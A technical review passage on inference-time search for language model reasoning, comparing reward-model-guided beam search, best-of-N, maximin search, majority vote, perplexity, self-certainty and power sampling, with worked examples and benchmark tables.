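Best-of-N exposes the answer to the scorer's errors once. A tree search does so at every round of pruning, and on partial answers, which are harder to judge. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse this by writing the score of a partial answer as

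score = value + bias + noise

The value is how promising the partial answer really is, for example the log-odds of reaching the right result from it. The bias is a fixed error of limited size that depends on the partial answer. The noise is Gaussian and independent between candidates. Joo and Klabjan assume that neither the bound on the bias nor the spread of the noise grows as the answer nears completion.

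A partial answer is viable if some continuation of it reaches the right result. A greedy search keeps only one partial answer per round, so it fails permanently as soon as one non-viable candidate outscores every viable one.

Suppose each round offers 16 candidates, of which 4 are viable, and the viable ones score higher on average by two standard deviations of the scorer's noise. This is a good scorer, and it would rank a viable candidate above a non-viable one 92% of the time. Even so, a non-viable candidate has about a 6% chance of winning the round. If every round carries the same risk, the chance that a viable candidate wins all ten of ten rounds is only 54%. Joo and Klabjan prove the general result that the risks of successive rounds compound.

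Joo and Klabjan's theorems set a minimum for the risk but don't show that it grows with the size of the search. In the example, the risk shrinks as the search grows, falling to 1.7% with 64 candidates per round in the same proportions. With 16 candidates and a beam that keeps four, the search fails only if four non-viable candidates outscore all the viable ones, which has about a 0.04% chance of happening. A wider beam doesn't remove the problem, as Joo and Klabjan note, but little of it remains if the noise is independent. If real beam searches lose good partial answers much more often than this, correlated errors are the more likely cause. Four near-copies of the same mistaken step will all get the same undeserved score, and together they can fill the beam.

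Their remedy, which they call maximin search, is aimed at exactly this kind of error. It assumes that similar partial answers have similar errors, where similarity comes from the reward model's own internal representations. It then chooses the set of partial answers with the best guaranteed total value, taking the worst pattern of errors that the assumption allows. In practice it adds up the scores of a set and subtracts a penalty:

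total score − B · √(sum of all pairwise similarities)

The sum includes each candidate's similarity to itself, which is 1, and B is an estimate of how large the errors can be. Suppose the search can keep two of three partial answers, which score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70. The first two are almost identical, and the third is unrelated to them. With B = 0.5, the near-copies come to 1.78 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.78, and the first and third come to 1.60 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.89. Maximin search therefore keeps the first and third, while ordinary beam search keeps the near-copies.

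Joo and Klabjan tested this on four mathematics benchmarks with two small generators and a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. These are the results for the generator Phi-3.5-mini on the 500 problems of MATH-500 with N = 64.

| Method | How it uses the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | Not at all | 45.8% |
| Beam search by likelihood | Not at all | 53.0% |
| Best-of-N | Final selection | 65.8% |
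| Beam search by reward model | Every step | 66.4% |
| Maximin search | Every step, with the penalty | 70.2% |

Comparing maximin search with reward-guided beam search isolates the effect of the penalty, because both use the same generator, reward model and budget. Maximin search scores 3.8 points higher, a gain of 19 problems, but with N = 16 the gain is 0.6 points. Reward-guided beam search barely beats best-of-N here. The 17-point gap between maximin search and the beam search that scored 53.0% in the table comes mostly from having a reward model at all, since that beam search keeps whatever text the generator finds most probable.

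The headline claim is an average improvement of 17–35% over reward-guided beam search. This figure is relative, and the two AIME competition benchmarks affect it heavily because accuracy on them is low and each has only 30 problems. For example, the other generator's improvement from 13.3% to 15.6% on AIME 2025 is a 17% relative gain but less than one extra problem solved. On the two larger benchmarks, the relative gain never exceeds about 6%. Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 settings, which is better evidence of a real effect than the size of the average improvement.

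It is less clear whether the penalty works for the stated reason. Keeping dissimilar partial answers also protects coverage, which falls when many paths share the same opening, so maximin search might help even if the scores had no shared errors. The main comparison doesn't include a search that keeps diverse partial answers by a simpler rule, which would have separated the two explanations. Joo and Klabjan also added artificial noise to the scores on 100 problems. At a noise level of 1.0, reward-guided beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. But the noise was independent between candidates, while the penalty is derived for errors that similar candidates share. The test shows that maximin search is robust to bad scores in general, which would also be true of any method that relies less on them.

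### Why imperfect scorers can still help

Still, a scorer does not necessarily have to be nearly perfect. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, study sequential Monte Carlo, a search method that keeps a pool of partial answers and copies or drops them at random in proportion to their weights. The weight at each step is the partial answer's new score divided by its previous one. If the scorer overrates a partial answer by a factor of two at step 5 and gets it right at step 6, the error doubles the answer's weight at step 5 and halves it at step 6, so it cancels. Beam search cannot correct errors this way, because it permanently drops lower-ranked candidates.

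The error that matters for this method is the Bellman error, which compares the score of a partial answer with the average score one step later. The two scores are equal for an accurate scorer, because the value of a partial answer is the average value of its continuations. Zhu and Lu show that if the two scores always agree to within a factor of 1 + ε, and ε is at most about 1/T for an answer with T steps, the computation needed grows as a power of T instead of exponentially.

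For an answer with 30 steps, their lower bound on the work contains the factor (1 + ε)²⁰, which is about 2 if ε is 1/30 and about 3,300 if ε is 0.5. If nothing limits the Bellman error and the scores can double or halve at each step, the corresponding factor is 2²⁰, or about a million. But the result is about growth rates, and the guarantee is far from practical. For the same 30 steps, with ε at 1/30 and an error of 10% in the final distribution, their sufficient condition requires a pool of about 2.9 million partial answers. Real systems may do well with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

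The analysis also treats the score of the finished answer as the true goal, which is a more serious limit for the question of bias. It explains why errors in step guidance can be tolerable, but it doesn't address errors in final selection. A reward model that consistently overrates long answers, and correctly predicts at every step how long the answer will be, has a Bellman error of zero, so the search will efficiently find long answers.

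In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2025) study final selection using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The generator is a statistical regression that produces k numerical guesses, and the judge gives higher scores to guesses closer to its own estimate of the answer, which may be wrong. More guesses always reduce the error if that estimate is only slightly off, but if it is badly off, the error grows once k passes an optimal value.

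An example with a single number shows why. Suppose the right answer is 0 and guesses vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, so one guess has an average squared error of 1. If the judge picks the guess closest to 0.5, the error falls towards 0.25 as the number of guesses grows, because the judge's target is wrong by less than a typical guess. If it picks the guess closest to 1, the error falls to 0.77 with two guesses, but rises to 0.79 with three and climbs back towards 1 as more are added. The first few guesses help because the judge can reject extreme values, but later ones only bring the result closer to the judge's wrong target.

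In the full model, the judge picks a guess at random, with higher-scoring guesses more likely, and a temperature sets how strongly it favours them. As the temperature drops towards strict best-of-k, where the judge always picks the top-scoring guess, the range of judges for which more guesses always help shrinks. At higher temperatures, a slightly wrong judge can do better than a perfect one. Weak selection moves the result only part of the way from the generator's average to the judge's target, so a target slightly beyond the truth can bring the result closer to the truth.

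Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same patterns with real models on GSM8K. When a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter language model with a simple prompt judged the answers, accuracy peaked at a limited number of samples. Errors fell almost steadily with more samples when the judge was a process reward model built for mathematics. Halder and Pehlevan describe the match as qualitative, which seems right, since the correctness of an answer to a word problem isn't measured by distance on a number line.

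Khalaf and colleagues also recommend softer selection. They tested it with small reward models trained on a gold model's preferences, some with a quarter of the labels deliberately corrupted, and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where hacking appeared, a well-chosen temperature kept the true reward near its peak instead of letting it collapse. Where a reward model's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting ignored the reward model. Their tuning algorithm needs some true scores to find the right temperature, so it can't help when the reward model is the only measure of quality.

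Other remedies penalise answers that the generator would rarely produce, because they assume a reward model is least reliable on such answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary best-of-N is optimal, up to the limits set by the data and computation, if the goal is to win comparisons against another system's answers and N is well chosen. Ordinary best-of-N is still open to reward hacking if N is too large. The paper's regularised version removes that danger, and its performance doesn't fall as N grows.

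## Experiments that remove the trained reward model

A search has to choose among its candidates, so experimenters who remove the reward model must replace it with another selection rule, such as a majority vote or the generator's own confidence. The experiment therefore compares two selection rules, and its result depends on the quality of both.

Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time, a vote over its candidates is right 55% of the time, and a reward model choosing among the same candidates is right 62% of the time. Replacing the reward model with the vote lowers accuracy by 7 points. That difference understates the value of the reward model's information, because a random pick would be right only 30% of the time. The other 25 points can't be credited to search alone, because the vote also uses information about how often each answer appears. The experiment can show whether a gain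 requires a trained reward model, and in this example most of it doesn't. The next section covers random picks, the only replacement that uses no information about the candidates.

### Votes, perplexity and self-certainty

Majority vote is biased towards the generator's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong, as in the pencil example. If a generator gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over 100 samples is right about 29% of the time and a vote over 1,000 about 4%. The 100 samples would contain about 40 correct answers, so a good reward model could still find one.

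Perplexity measures how predictable a text is under the generator's probabilities. The calculation averages the log probabilities that the generator gave each token, and a lower perplexity means a more predictable text. The generator has already computed these probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra compute. It is biased towards fluent and repetitive text, and towards mistakes to which the generator gives high probability.

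Some methods sum the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, which creates a bias towards short answers because every extra token lowers the total. A 100-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.90 has a total of −10.5, while a 200-token answer with a typical probability of 0.94 has a total of −12.4. Summing therefore favours the first answer, even though the second has the higher average.

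*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) uses the generator's whole distribution over possible next tokens, not only the probability of the token it wrote:

self-certainty = −(1/nV) · Σ log(V · p(j)), summed over all n positions in the answer and all V tokens in the vocabulary

Here p(j) is the probability of token j at a given position. The score is zero if every token is equally likely and rises as the distribution becomes more uneven. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 90/10 split scores 0.51. The paper found that this type of measure separated right from wrong answers better than the other confidence measures it tried, and was the best at selecting answers when N was larger. One reason the paper gives is that an early mistake lowers the generator's confidence in later steps, even if those steps have no further errors.

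Self-certainty can't detect an error that the generator makes confidently. If the generator always treats the pencil question as ten pencils sold from every box, the score for 6 may be as high as the score for 26 would otherwise be. The formula also weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so with tens of thousands of tokens, the score depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of irrelevant tokens are.

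### Majority vote against reward models

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared majority vote with best-of-N under two outcome and two process reward models. With ten samples per question on MATH-500, best-of-N beat the vote by less than 5 points for most generators. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen generator, it did worse than the vote under all four reward models.

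In a later comparison with 32 samples, the effect of replacing the reward model with a vote depended heavily on which reward model was used. The Qwen generator scored 46% on MATH with a single answer, 64% with a vote, and 65% and 61% using best-of-N with an outcome reward model and a process reward model, respectively. The vote therefore gained almost as much as the outcome reward model and more than the process reward model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama generator scored 38% with a single answer, 57% with a vote, 47% with the outcome reward model and 62% with the process reward model. For that generator, a vote scores 10 points higher than the outcome reward model but 5 points lower than the process reward model.

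Li and colleagues then sorted the questions by how often the generator answered them correctly in ten tries. The table shows the number of questions answered correctly, calculated from their percentages for the Qwen generator with 128 samples per question.

| Difficulty level | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right 9 or 10 times in ten) | 163 | 161 | 162 | 144 |
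| 2 | 83 | 82 | 77 | 59 |
| 3 | 56 | 45 | 39 | 44 |
| 4 | 65 | 32 | 38 | 35 |
| 5 (right 0 or 1 time in ten) | 133 | 7 | 23 | 29 |
| All | 500 | 327 | 339 | 311 |

On the three easier levels, the process reward model selected 41 fewer correct answers than the vote, but on the two harder levels it selected 25 more. Li and colleagues conclude that reward models can hurt performance on simple questions.

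Part of this pattern follows from how they defined difficulty. If the generator is right nine times in ten, a vote over 128 samples is almost certain to be right, so any other rule can only match it or do worse. If the generator is right at most one time in ten, the vote will usually fail, so another rule has plenty of room to do better.

Comparing the results with a random pick avoids this problem. On level 1, a random pick would be right about 90% of the time or more, and the process reward model was right 88% of the time. It seems to have added nothing on these questions, and may have done some harm. On level 5, a random pick would be right about 10% of the time at most, and the two reward models were right 17% and 22% of the time. They selected correct answers that the vote could not. These baselines are approximate because they rest on only ten tries per question.

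The pattern also appears, less strongly, with the MATH dataset's own difficulty levels, which don't depend on the generator. The vote beat the process reward model by 93% to 79% on the easiest level and lost by 37% to 46% on the hardest. On GSM8K, however, the process reward model lost only 1.4 points on the easiest questions and beat the vote overall, by 87.8% to 83.2%. The same reward model is better at finding faulty steps in GSM8K solutions than in MATH solutions, scoring 70.8 and 53.6 on a benchmark for that task. The harm on easy questions may therefore come more from a weak reward model than from the questions being easy.

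The overall totals are less reliable than the differences between levels. When Li and colleagues repeated best-of-N five times on MATH with this generator and process reward model, accuracy ranged from 61% to 70%. The vote and the process reward model differ by 16 questions overall, or about 3 points, which is well within that 9-point spread. The gap of 23 questions out of 83 on level 2 is much harder to attribute to chance.

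### Changing only the final choice in a tree search

Li and colleagues also ran Monte Carlo tree search, with 32 passes through the tree for each of 200 questions, and chose the final answer either by vote or by highest reward. The reward model guided the search in both versions, so voting removed it only from the final selection. Voting again did better on easy questions, while choosing by reward did better on hard ones.

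This test is cleaner than most because the guidance stays the same while the final choice changes. It shows that a reward model can be useful for guidance but the wrong tool for picking the final answer on easy questions. It can't show how useful the guidance was, since both versions used it.

### Are the top-scored wrong answers unusually rare?

Accuracy stopped improving at around 30 samples while coverage kept rising. To find out why, Li and colleagues took the wrong candidate with the highest reward score for each question and counted how many other candidates gave the same answer. At 128 samples, these wrong answers usually appeared fewer than three times. Li and colleagues suggest that reward models misjudge unusual answers because they learn from a limited range of right and wrong ones.

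That explanation is plausible, but rare answers would often score highest even if the scores were random. Suppose 60 of the 128 candidates are wrong, 20 of them share one answer, and the other 40 each give a different one. Random scoring would rank a one-off answer highest among the wrong candidates two times out of three. On the easiest questions, which make up a third of the benchmark, only about 13 of the 128 candidates are wrong, so a wrong answer could rarely be common. The finding needs a comparison with random scores before it can count as evidence of a bias towards rare answers.

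Li and colleagues also counted how often the selected answer changed from right to wrong as they added samples. This happened more often with reward models than with the vote. However, a single new candidate can change which answer has the top reward score, while it rarely changes the result of a vote over many candidates. Since overall accuracy stayed roughly level, changes from wrong to right must have been nearly as common as changes from right to wrong.

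Best-of-N got steadily worse as the temperature rose, while the vote and coverage barely changed until the temperature passed about 0.9. Below that point, the samples still contained correct answers, so the loss came from selection. Wrong answers became more varied at higher temperatures, which hardly affects a vote but gives a reward model more kinds of mistakes to judge.

If rare wrong answers are the problem, adding up the scores of matching answers should help, since a one-off answer gets only one score. Li and colleagues built the search method CRISP partly on this idea, a form of weighted voting. Without this step, CRISP's accuracy fell from 73% to 71% with the outcome reward model and from 78% to 75% with the process reward model. The step seems to help, but it would also help by averaging out ordinary noise.

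### The same beam search with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues replaced the reward model in beam search with the generator's own perplexity as the score for each step, and compared this with a version that used a process reward model called Math-Shepherd. They ran the searches with three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. With a beam width of k, each of k partial answers gets k possible next steps, and the search keeps the best k of the k² results. A width of 1 means a single sample with no selection.

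| Generator | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% | +0.1 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% | −5.4 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% | −3.9 |
| Qwen | Reward model | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% | +3.4 |
| Llama | Reward model | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% | +6.2 |
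| Mistral | Reward model | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% | +8.9 |

Both halves of the table use the same generators, questions and number of candidates, and their results at width 1 agree to within half a point. The extra search improved results by several points with the reward model, but had no effect or made them worse with perplexity. This is good evidence that the gain depended on the scorer. All three generators show a gain with the reward model, each of about two standard errors. The losses with perplexity are weaker evidence, at about 1.5 standard errors for Llama and 1.2 for Mistral.

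The two scorers also differed in that the perplexity score covered the whole text so far, while the reward model's score covered only the latest step. Late in a long answer, candidates from the same parent share most of their text, so one new step can barely change their perplexity. Perplexity of the latest step alone might have worked better, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Dalal and colleagues looked for direct signs that perplexity was misleading the search. In 25 biology questions where the single sample was right and the width-4 search was wrong, the search's answer consistently had the better perplexity score. But selecting for a score improves it whether the answer is right or wrong. In 44% of the biology selections, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart, and in one case the search rejected a path to the right answer by 0.009. Small margins are consistent with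 nearly random choices, although they also depend on the scale of the score.

### The width limit

Dalal and colleagues explain the results with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates. By the extreme-value reasoning described in the last section, the best score among n − 1 wrong candidates exceeds their true quality by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), where σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's noise. If the right candidate's quality is higher by Δ, the two are level when

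n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

The largest useful beam width is the square root of this number, rounded down. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, the formula gives 16 candidates and a width of 4. If Δ equals σ, it gives 2.6 candidates and a width of 1, which means no search.

The derivation assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent between candidates and equally large for all of them. It also assumes that exactly one candidate is right and that the wrong ones are equally bad. Dalal and colleagues describe the single right candidate as the hardest case, so search could remain useful beyond the limit. They inferred a limit of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the reward model from the accuracies in the table, without measuring Δ or σ, so those accuracies can't also be used to test the formula.

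The formula shows roughly when the best wrong candidate starts to outscore the right one, but selection can still beat a random pick beyond that point. With Δ equal to σ and 16 candidates, the right candidate has the top score about 26% of the time, while a random pick would find it 6% of the time. As in the last section, independent errors of equal size can't push accuracy below that of a single sample. If the losses with perplexity are real, they must come from something the assumptions leave out, such as a tendency for wrong steps to be more predictable than right ones.

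### Comparisons that use no trained reward model

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of selecting and revising answers without a trained reward model. They tested general-purpose models and reasoning models, which have had extra training to work through problems at length. They drew up to 256 samples per question from the general-purpose models and up to 100 from the reasoning models. In best-of-N, the generator scored each of its own answers three times on a scale from −100 to +100, and the scores were averaged.

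Majority vote usually did best. For two reasoning models, almost every other method did worse than the vote, including best-of-N and methods in which the model repeatedly revised its answer. General-purpose models sometimes did better with a more elaborate method. These results show that a vote is hard to beat when the generator judges its own answers, since it may miss the same errors it made in writing them. They don't show how a separately trained reward model would compare. The vote also didn't work on the programming benchmark, where correct programs rarely match word for word. Because of the cost, Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran some of the revision methods only once.

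They also found that a general-purpose 70-billion-parameter Llama model never matched a reasoning model built on a Llama model of the same size, no matter how many samples they drew from it in their tests. The reasoning model had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. An experiment that uses no reward model at test time can therefore still depend on a reward signal that influenced the generator earlier.

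For the reasoning models, right answers tended to be shorter than wrong ones to the same question, and contained fewer words such as "wait" and "perhaps". This suggests a selection rule that needs very little compute. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on counts of these words, and it predicted correctness with F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for two models. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models were right. If 76% of the answers were correct, a classifier that labeled every answer correct would also reach 0.86. In any case, the classifier is itself a small trained reward model, and it doesn't check the reasoning.

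Other methods choose an answer before it is finished. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, start N answers and wait until no two of them are identical. Over the next 20 tokens, they repeatedly reduce each answer's hidden states, the internal numbers the generator computes while processing text, to a single number and pick the answer whose number is closest to the others. The generator finishes only the answer that wins most of these comparisons.

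Like a vote, this rule favours a typical candidate, so it should fail where the typical path is wrong. The rule cut memory use during generation by over 90% and running time by about half. With the same number of candidates, it did slightly worse than best-of-N with a reward model on mathematics, but with ten or more candidates it could beat both the vote and the reward model on three other benchmarks.

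Wang, Zhang and colleagues also compared their rule with random choice. When i of the five candidates are right, a random pick succeeds i/5 of the time. Their rule did clearly better on questions of varying difficulty, while comparing the wording of the unfinished answers did about as well as a random pick. So the hidden states carried some information about which answer would turn out right before the text did.

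This study used Math-Shepherd, the same reward model that Dalal and colleagues used. It sometimes did worse than a vote outside mathematics here, although it improved beam search across ten subjects in their experiment. The two findings don't conflict, because Dalal and colleagues compared it with a single sample rather than a vote.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) claim large gains with no reward model, no extra training and only one returned answer. Their method aims to sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

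Lowering the temperature also sharpens the distribution, but one token at a time, without regard to what follows. Suppose an answer can begin with step A, which leads to one full answer with probability 0.4, or step B, which leads to three full answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A becomes the more likely start. The matching temperature also gives A a weight of 0.16, but it gives B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, more than twice as much. The power distribution therefore favours steps that lead to a single very likely text.

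Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because that would require the probability of every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The generator writes a block of text, goes back to a random point, and rewrites everything after it. The method then accepts or rejects the new version based largely on how likely the generator finds it compared with the old one. The generator attempts ten such rewrites after each block. These are the results on MATH-500, alongside those of models trained by reinforcement learning on similar problems.

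| Generator | Ordinary sample | Low-temperature sample | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

The reported gain for the first generator is 25.2 points, but a single low-temperature sample gains 19.4 points without any search. Rewriting adds the other 5.8 points and uses almost nine times as many tokens. It adds 7.8 and 3.0 points for the other two generators. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a faster approximation, cuts the delay by a factor of more than ten and reports similar benefits.

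Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these methods don't really sample from the power distribution. In one version, which keeps 64 partial answers and copies the promising ones, the effective number of distinct answers fell to about eight within 64 tokens. They compared it with simple ways of picking likely text from 16 low-temperature candidates. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B before instruction training, with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a second benchmark.

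| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One low-temperature sample | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| Highest total log-probability | 62.6% | 32.2% |
| Highest average log-probability | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Keep the four likeliest every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 29.7% |
| Power sampling with 64 partial answers | 70.6% | 31.9% |

The fourth method is essentially a beam search by likelihood, and it scores within a point of power sampling on mathematics. This supports the view that power sampling works as a search for likely text, with the generator's own probabilities used as the score.

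The same comparison helps explain why Dalal and colleagues found no gain from perplexity. Beam search by likelihood raised accuracy on MATH-500 for all three generators that Talwar and colleagues tested, by 1.5 to 6.9 points, but lowered it on GPQA for all three, by 1.7 to 2.9 points. Joo and Klabjan's likelihood beam search, described in the last section, also beat a single answer on MATH-500. Each GPQA loss amounts to only a few questions, because the set used here has 198. Still, likelihood seems to be a useful guide in competition mathematics and a poor one in some other subjects, and most of the questions that Dalal and colleagues used came from a wider mix of subjects.

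Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution more closely. The instruction-trained Qwen model scored 78.4% on MATH-500 this way, its best result with any method. But the version without instruction training produced answers that were much too short, because shorter texts have higher total probability. The approximate samplers avoid this bias only because they don't reach their target distribution.

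Power sampling has done less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. On 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, against 13.3% for a single answer at temperature zero. On 90 earlier problems, it scored 10.0%, against 11.1%. Compared with ordinary sampling, it raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22% and roughly doubled the share that ended in repetition, as one would expect when selecting for predictable text.

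*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains when sharpening should work. A generator can give the right answer more probability than any single wrong one and still usually be wrong, because the wrong answers are more probable in total. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and seven wrong ones have 10% each, sharpening with α = 4 raises the right one to 92%. But sharpening, like majority vote, fails when a wrong answer is the most probable. If one wrong answer has 40% and three others have 10% each, the same α lowers the right answer from 30% to 24%.

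The two methods can still favour different answers, because sharpening weights complete texts and a vote counts final answers. Suppose 30 different solutions with a probability of 1% each reach the right answer, while a single wrong solution has a probability of 10%. A vote favours the right answer by three to one. With α = 2, the right solutions have a combined weight of 0.003 and the wrong one has 0.01, so sharpening favours the wrong answer.

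The paper's main result is that training can build the sharpening into the generator. After this training, the model recovered, with a single answer, 94% of the gain that the untrained model got from 16 candidates. Most of that gain therefore didn't require search at test time, although the training used a search scored by the generator's probabilities.

### Why the remaining gain isn't the contribution of search

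The results from Talwar and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement for the reward model matters. Selecting from 16 low-temperature candidates by total log-probability changed accuracy on MATH-500 by −0.5 points, while selecting by average log-probability changed it by +4.1. Both rules used the same generator and number of candidates, and neither used a reward model. An experimenter who called the result "the gain from search alone" would report a small loss with the first rule and a clear gain with the second.

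Some evidence also suggests that the gains from voting and from a reward model depend on different things. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, measured how much best-of-64 improved accuracy for 56 combinations of model, training method and task. On 50 of them, the average spread of a model's answers alone ranked the gains almost as well as their full predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A reward model tended to help more when the model's answers varied more.

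An earlier version of their predictor, tested on 32 combinations, also ranked reward-model gains well, but its correlation with majority-vote gains was 0.00. The margin of error is ±0.46, so a moderate relationship remains possible. If the difference is real, a simple explanation is that a majority vote needs several candidates to agree on the correct answer, while Zhang and Li note that a reward model can pick out a correct answer that appears only rarely. The same candidates can therefore produce a small gain from voting and a large gain under a reward model.

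## Experiments that randomise the choices made during search

A random-choice control selects candidates at random instead of by score. If a beam search generates eight next steps and keeps the four with the highest scores, the control generates eight and keeps four at random. The branching, the number of candidates and the length limit stay the same.

Choosing at random comes closer to removing the reward model than replacing it with a vote or with perplexity, because a random choice uses no information about the candidates. The result therefore doesn't depend on how good the replacement is. The zero-gain result also provides a check, since it implies that a search that makes every choice at random, including which answer to return, should be as accurate as a single sample. If it isn't, something other than the scores is filtering the candidates.

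For the same reason, a plain single sample, such as a width-1 run from Dalal and colleagues, can stand in for a fully random search.

Most published controls randomise only some of the choices. For example, an experiment may randomise step guidance but still use the reward model to select the final output.

### How value-guided search works

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a control of this kind in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their generators were DeepSeek reasoning models, which often write more than 10,000 tokens on a competition problem. Such texts don't divide neatly into steps, so the search works with blocks of 4,096 tokens. Its scorer is a value model, a reward model that estimates how likely a partial answer is to end up correct.

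To make the training data, generators of four sizes wrote 14 solutions to each of about 45,000 mathematics problems. The researchers cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest generator, with 1.5 billion parameters, finish it from there. This produced 2.5 million completions, each labelled correct, incorrect, or incomplete if the text hit the 16,384-token limit. The value model, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict the label from every position in the completion. Its score is the probability it gives to "correct", which depends on how the smallest generator would continue the solution.

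With a budget of 256, the search generates 256 opening blocks and keeps the 128 highest-scoring ones. It then generates two continuations of each, keeps the best 128 again, and repeats this until the answers are complete. At most four blocks fit within the length limit, so an answer goes through only a few rounds of selection. At larger budgets, the system runs several separate searches to keep the answers diverse. A vote weighted by the value model's scores then determines the final answer.

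### What the control randomises

Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared guided search with "random search", which uses the same width, block size and number of separate searches but randomly chooses which blocks to keep. Guided search was more accurate across the budgets they tested. A hybrid, in which about half of the separate searches used the value model and half chose randomly, had an accuracy roughly between the two. The paper plots these results without stating the accuracies, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

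Random search still uses the value model to weight the final vote, so its accuracy is not the accuracy of search without a reward model. The control measures only what the value model adds by guiding the search, on top of what it adds by weighting the vote.

The random-search control is still more informative than a comparison between guided search and a weighted vote over independent samples. With the same budget of 256, independent sampling gives 256 votes, while search gives only 128 because it discards half of its blocks. The surviving answers can also share openings. If a single search keeps 128 of the 256 blocks at random in each round, about a quarter of the partial answers lose both of their continuations each time, and after four blocks the 128 answers come from only about 66 different openings. Random search has both disadvantages too, so they largely cancel when it is compared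 with guided search. They may not cancel completely, because two continuations of the same text tend to get similar scores, and guided search may therefore discard whole families of answers more often than random search does.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a control with a similar limit. The paper's method builds programs layer by layer, and the control keeps every rule about which parts fit together but fills each slot at random. Of the 213 programs from the guided search, 45% were more than 70% accurate, compared with 2% of the 64 random ones. But the best guided program reached 81.6% and the best random one 76.6%, a gap of only 5 points. Picking the best program from a pool is itself a selection by score, and it recovers much of the accuracy that random construction loses. The measured effect of guidance is therefore much smaller when an experiment compares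 only the best programs than when it compares typical ones.

*Value Probes* (2026) found that random branching without any ranking beat a simpler procedure in automated audits of language models. Adding a ranking signal raised the results further.

### Dividing up a gain step by step

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also report enough intermediate results to measure the gain as each component is added. The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a budget of 256. Accuracies are averages over four high-school mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, and the figures in brackets are gains over the row above. The second column gives the same measurements with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family.

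| System | With the value model | With the Qwen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% (+20.3) | 39.7% (+20.3) |
| Weighted vote | 43.2% (+3.5) | 39.8% (+0.1) |
| Guided search with a weighted vote | 45.7% (+2.5) | 40.2% (+0.4) |

The share of the total gain that appears before any reward model is used is 77% with the value model and 98% with the Qwen model. A paper could truthfully report that search guided by the Qwen model doubled the generator's accuracy, from 19.4% to 40.2%, but the reward model accounts for only half a percentage point of that increase.

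This kind of misreading is easy to make with a weighted vote. If the weights are unrelated to correctness, the answer with the most votes will usually still have the largest total, so a vote weighted by a useless scorer will be about as accurate as a plain vote. The same scorer would be easier to detect with best-of-N, because accuracy would fall to that of a single sample.

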